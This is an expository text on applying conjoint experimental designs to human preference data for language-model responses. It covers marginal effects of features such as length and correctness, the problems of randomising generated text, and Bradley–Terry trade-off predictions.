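Political scientists use conjoint experiments to make features vary independently. People choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, and a computer draws each candidate's age, profession and other attributes at random. If older candidates win more often, the reason can't be that they are also more likely to be lawyers, because the design makes age and profession independent. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues set out the statistical basis for these experiments in 2014.

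The usual estimate is the average marginal component effect, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar define for preference pairs. It is the average change in the probability of winning when one feature changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(z_j=1,\,Z_{-j};\,Z') - L(z_j=0,\,Z_{-j};\,Z')\big].$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature of interest, $Z_{-j}$ are the response's other features, and $Z'$ are the features of the response it is compared with. The average is over the combinations the experiment produces, so the effect depends on the design as well as on people's tastes.

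For instance, suppose people always choose a correct answer over a wrong one. When both answers are correct or both are wrong, they choose the longer one 70% of the time if the lengths differ. If half of all answers are long and half are correct, making an answer long raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If 90% are correct, the effect rises to 16 points, because more pairs tie on correctness. A developer with better generators would therefore find a larger effect of length among people with the same preferences. Conjoint results need to specify a target population of responses as well as one of labellers.

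Text is harder to randomise than a table of attributes. A computer can change a candidate's age and leave the rest of the profile alone, but a language model has to write a whole text with the assigned features. It may fail to write an answer that is both complete and very short, or it may add hedging to every answer that is supposed to contain an error. If the analyst discards these failures, the features become dependent again, because some combinations fail more often than others. Comparing responses by the instructions the model received avoids this problem, but the result is the effect of an instruction such as "be brief", including everything the model changed to follow it.

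A program can add bold text or reorder a list without changing the words. Researchers can also vary the substance of short, structured texts, as Fong and Grimmer did with interchangeable passages. This is harder with a proof or a piece of code, where changing one step may make the rest wrong.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose targeted interventions that create pairs differing in only one latent factor. Each judgement is easier to interpret than in a full conjoint design, where several features differ at once, but the approach requires more judgements. With five yes-or-no features, 1,000 single-feature pairs provide 200 comparisons for each feature. In 1,000 fully randomised pairs, each feature differs about 500 times, although variation in the other features adds noise.

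Single-feature pairs also don't show how people weigh one feature against another, so those trade-offs have to be inferred from the model's assumptions. Suppose 80% of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, and 60% prefer a thorough answer to a thin one, when the answers are otherwise the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, correctness adds 1.39 to an answer's score and thoroughness adds 0.41, so the model predicts that 73% would choose a correct but thin answer over a thorough but wrong one. Only pairs that put the two features in conflict can test that prediction. A developer could build most of the dataset from single-feature pairs and reserve some labels for pairs that do.
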